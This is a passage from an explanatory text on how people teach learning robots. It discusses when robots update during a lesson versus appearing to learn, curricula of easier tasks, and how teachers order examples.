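| Iterative | At intervals during the lesson | A robot updates after each corridor it crosses |
| Step | Continuously | A robot adjusts what it knows at every moment |

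A robot can also mix levels. It might adjust its grip immediately but wait until the end of the day to update its map.

To apply the scale, a researcher first records when the robot updates, then looks for the first visible sign of a change, because the teacher can judge only by what is visible. The update and the visible change can be far apart, as they were for the slow robot in Gietl's experiment. Its skill score rose by 11 points after every correct demonstration, but the kind of mistake it made changed only when the score passed about 33% and 67%, which happened after the fourth and seventh demonstrations. A teacher who had given three good demonstrations would have seen the same kind of failure each time, and could reasonably have concluded that the robot had learned nothing.

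The opposite happened with Vollmer and colleagues' robot. It never updated, but its gaze followed the demonstration from moment to moment, so Dallas and colleagues classify it as having no coupling while appearing to have step coupling. People infer learning from a robot's behaviour because they can't see inside it. The same inference is usually right about another person, because someone who watches closely and then tries the action is probably learning. It then makes sense to slow down and repeat the difficult part.

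Effort spent on a robot that isn't learning can still be useful, because some robots learn from the demonstrations later. Dallas and colleagues regard this effort as wasted, which is true only if nobody ever uses the demonstrations. They also review a 2023 study by Hou and colleagues in which a robot changed its position between demonstrations, although it would not learn until the lesson was over. Its teachers valued giving it varied examples more than teachers of a robot that stayed still did, and it performed better afterwards. A misleading impression that a robot is learning can therefore lead people to teach it in a useful way.

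The review covers 20 studies from the 195 references in the paper by Baraka and colleagues. None of the robots had true step coupling on its own, though some combined continuous learning with occasional feedback. The review concludes that people tend to give repetitive demonstrations to robots that learn only after the lesson, and that updating during the lesson helps. But the studies used different robots, tasks and algorithms, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of coupling. A better test would give people the same robot and vary only how often it updates and, separately, how often it appears to update.

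The distinction also matters for earlier experiments with scripted learners, such as the dog that improved whatever its teacher did. These experiments are good evidence of how people respond to apparent progress. But a teacher whose adjustments have no effect on the learner can't find out which of them work, and she might teach quite differently over a longer course of lessons.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

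A teacher can also make the task easier. For example, some people in the video study by Hilpert and colleagues wanted to remove vases from the cleaning robot's room. If the teacher adds the difficulties back as the learner improves, the result is a curriculum, a series of tasks that leads up to the one she wants the robot to do. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) surveys this approach for reinforcement learners.

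Starting a robot partway to the goal can reduce the number of attempts it needs to learn a task. Suppose a robot has four possible moves at each step, needs ten right moves in a row, and gets a reward only at the end. If it moves at random, it will succeed about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or roughly once in a million. If the teacher first starts it five moves from the goal, it will succeed about once in 4⁵ attempts, or 1,024. Once it has mastered that half, she moves it back to the beginning, where it needs only five right moves by chance to reach the part it knows. The two stages together take about 2,000 attempts to produce their first successes, plus the practice needed to master each half.

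Most research on curricula has looked for automatic ways to choose the next task, but *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks* studies how people without expertise in machine learning choose it. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues had participants choose a series of tasks for a learner in a puzzle world similar to Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The learner also received evaluative feedback.

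They were able to design curricula that gave better overall performance than starting from scratch on the final task. Changing how the learner was praised and criticized within each task did not change which curricula were better. This suggests that a good order of tasks can help with more than one style of teacher.

If a learner that practices on easier tasks first beats one that starts from scratch, the easier tasks were useful preparation, but this doesn't show that it helps for people to watch the learner and match each task to its progress, which is what would make a curriculum scaffolding in the strict sense. To test this, researchers could let half the teachers see how the learner was doing before choosing each task, and have the other half fix the whole series in advance.

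People also have to choose the order of examples within a single task, and their instincts don't always suit the learner. According to *A User Study on Robot Skill Learning Without a Cost Function* (2018), Cakmak and Thomaz found that people teaching a robot simple concepts did not use the most efficient examples. People often begin with the clearest cases and work towards the borderline ones.

Suppose a robot must learn which of 15 boxes are light enough to lift. It knows there is a single weight limit, so there are 16 possible answers, from "none" to "all 15". If the limit falls somewhere in the middle, an ideal teacher needs only two examples, the heaviest box the robot should lift and the lightest one it should leave alone. A robot that chose its own examples could halve the possibilities with each one, so it would need four. A teacher who starts with the lightest and heaviest boxes and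 works inwards rules out only one answer at a time, so she has to show all 15.

But this assumes the robot already knows that weight matters. If it doesn't, two boxes just either side of the limit could mislead it, because they weigh nearly the same and may differ much more in colour or size. The difference in weight is much easier to notice between the lightest and heaviest boxes. Starting with clear cases is therefore sensible for a robot that doesn't know weight matters but inefficient for one that does, and a teacher who can't tell which she has will find it hard to choose.
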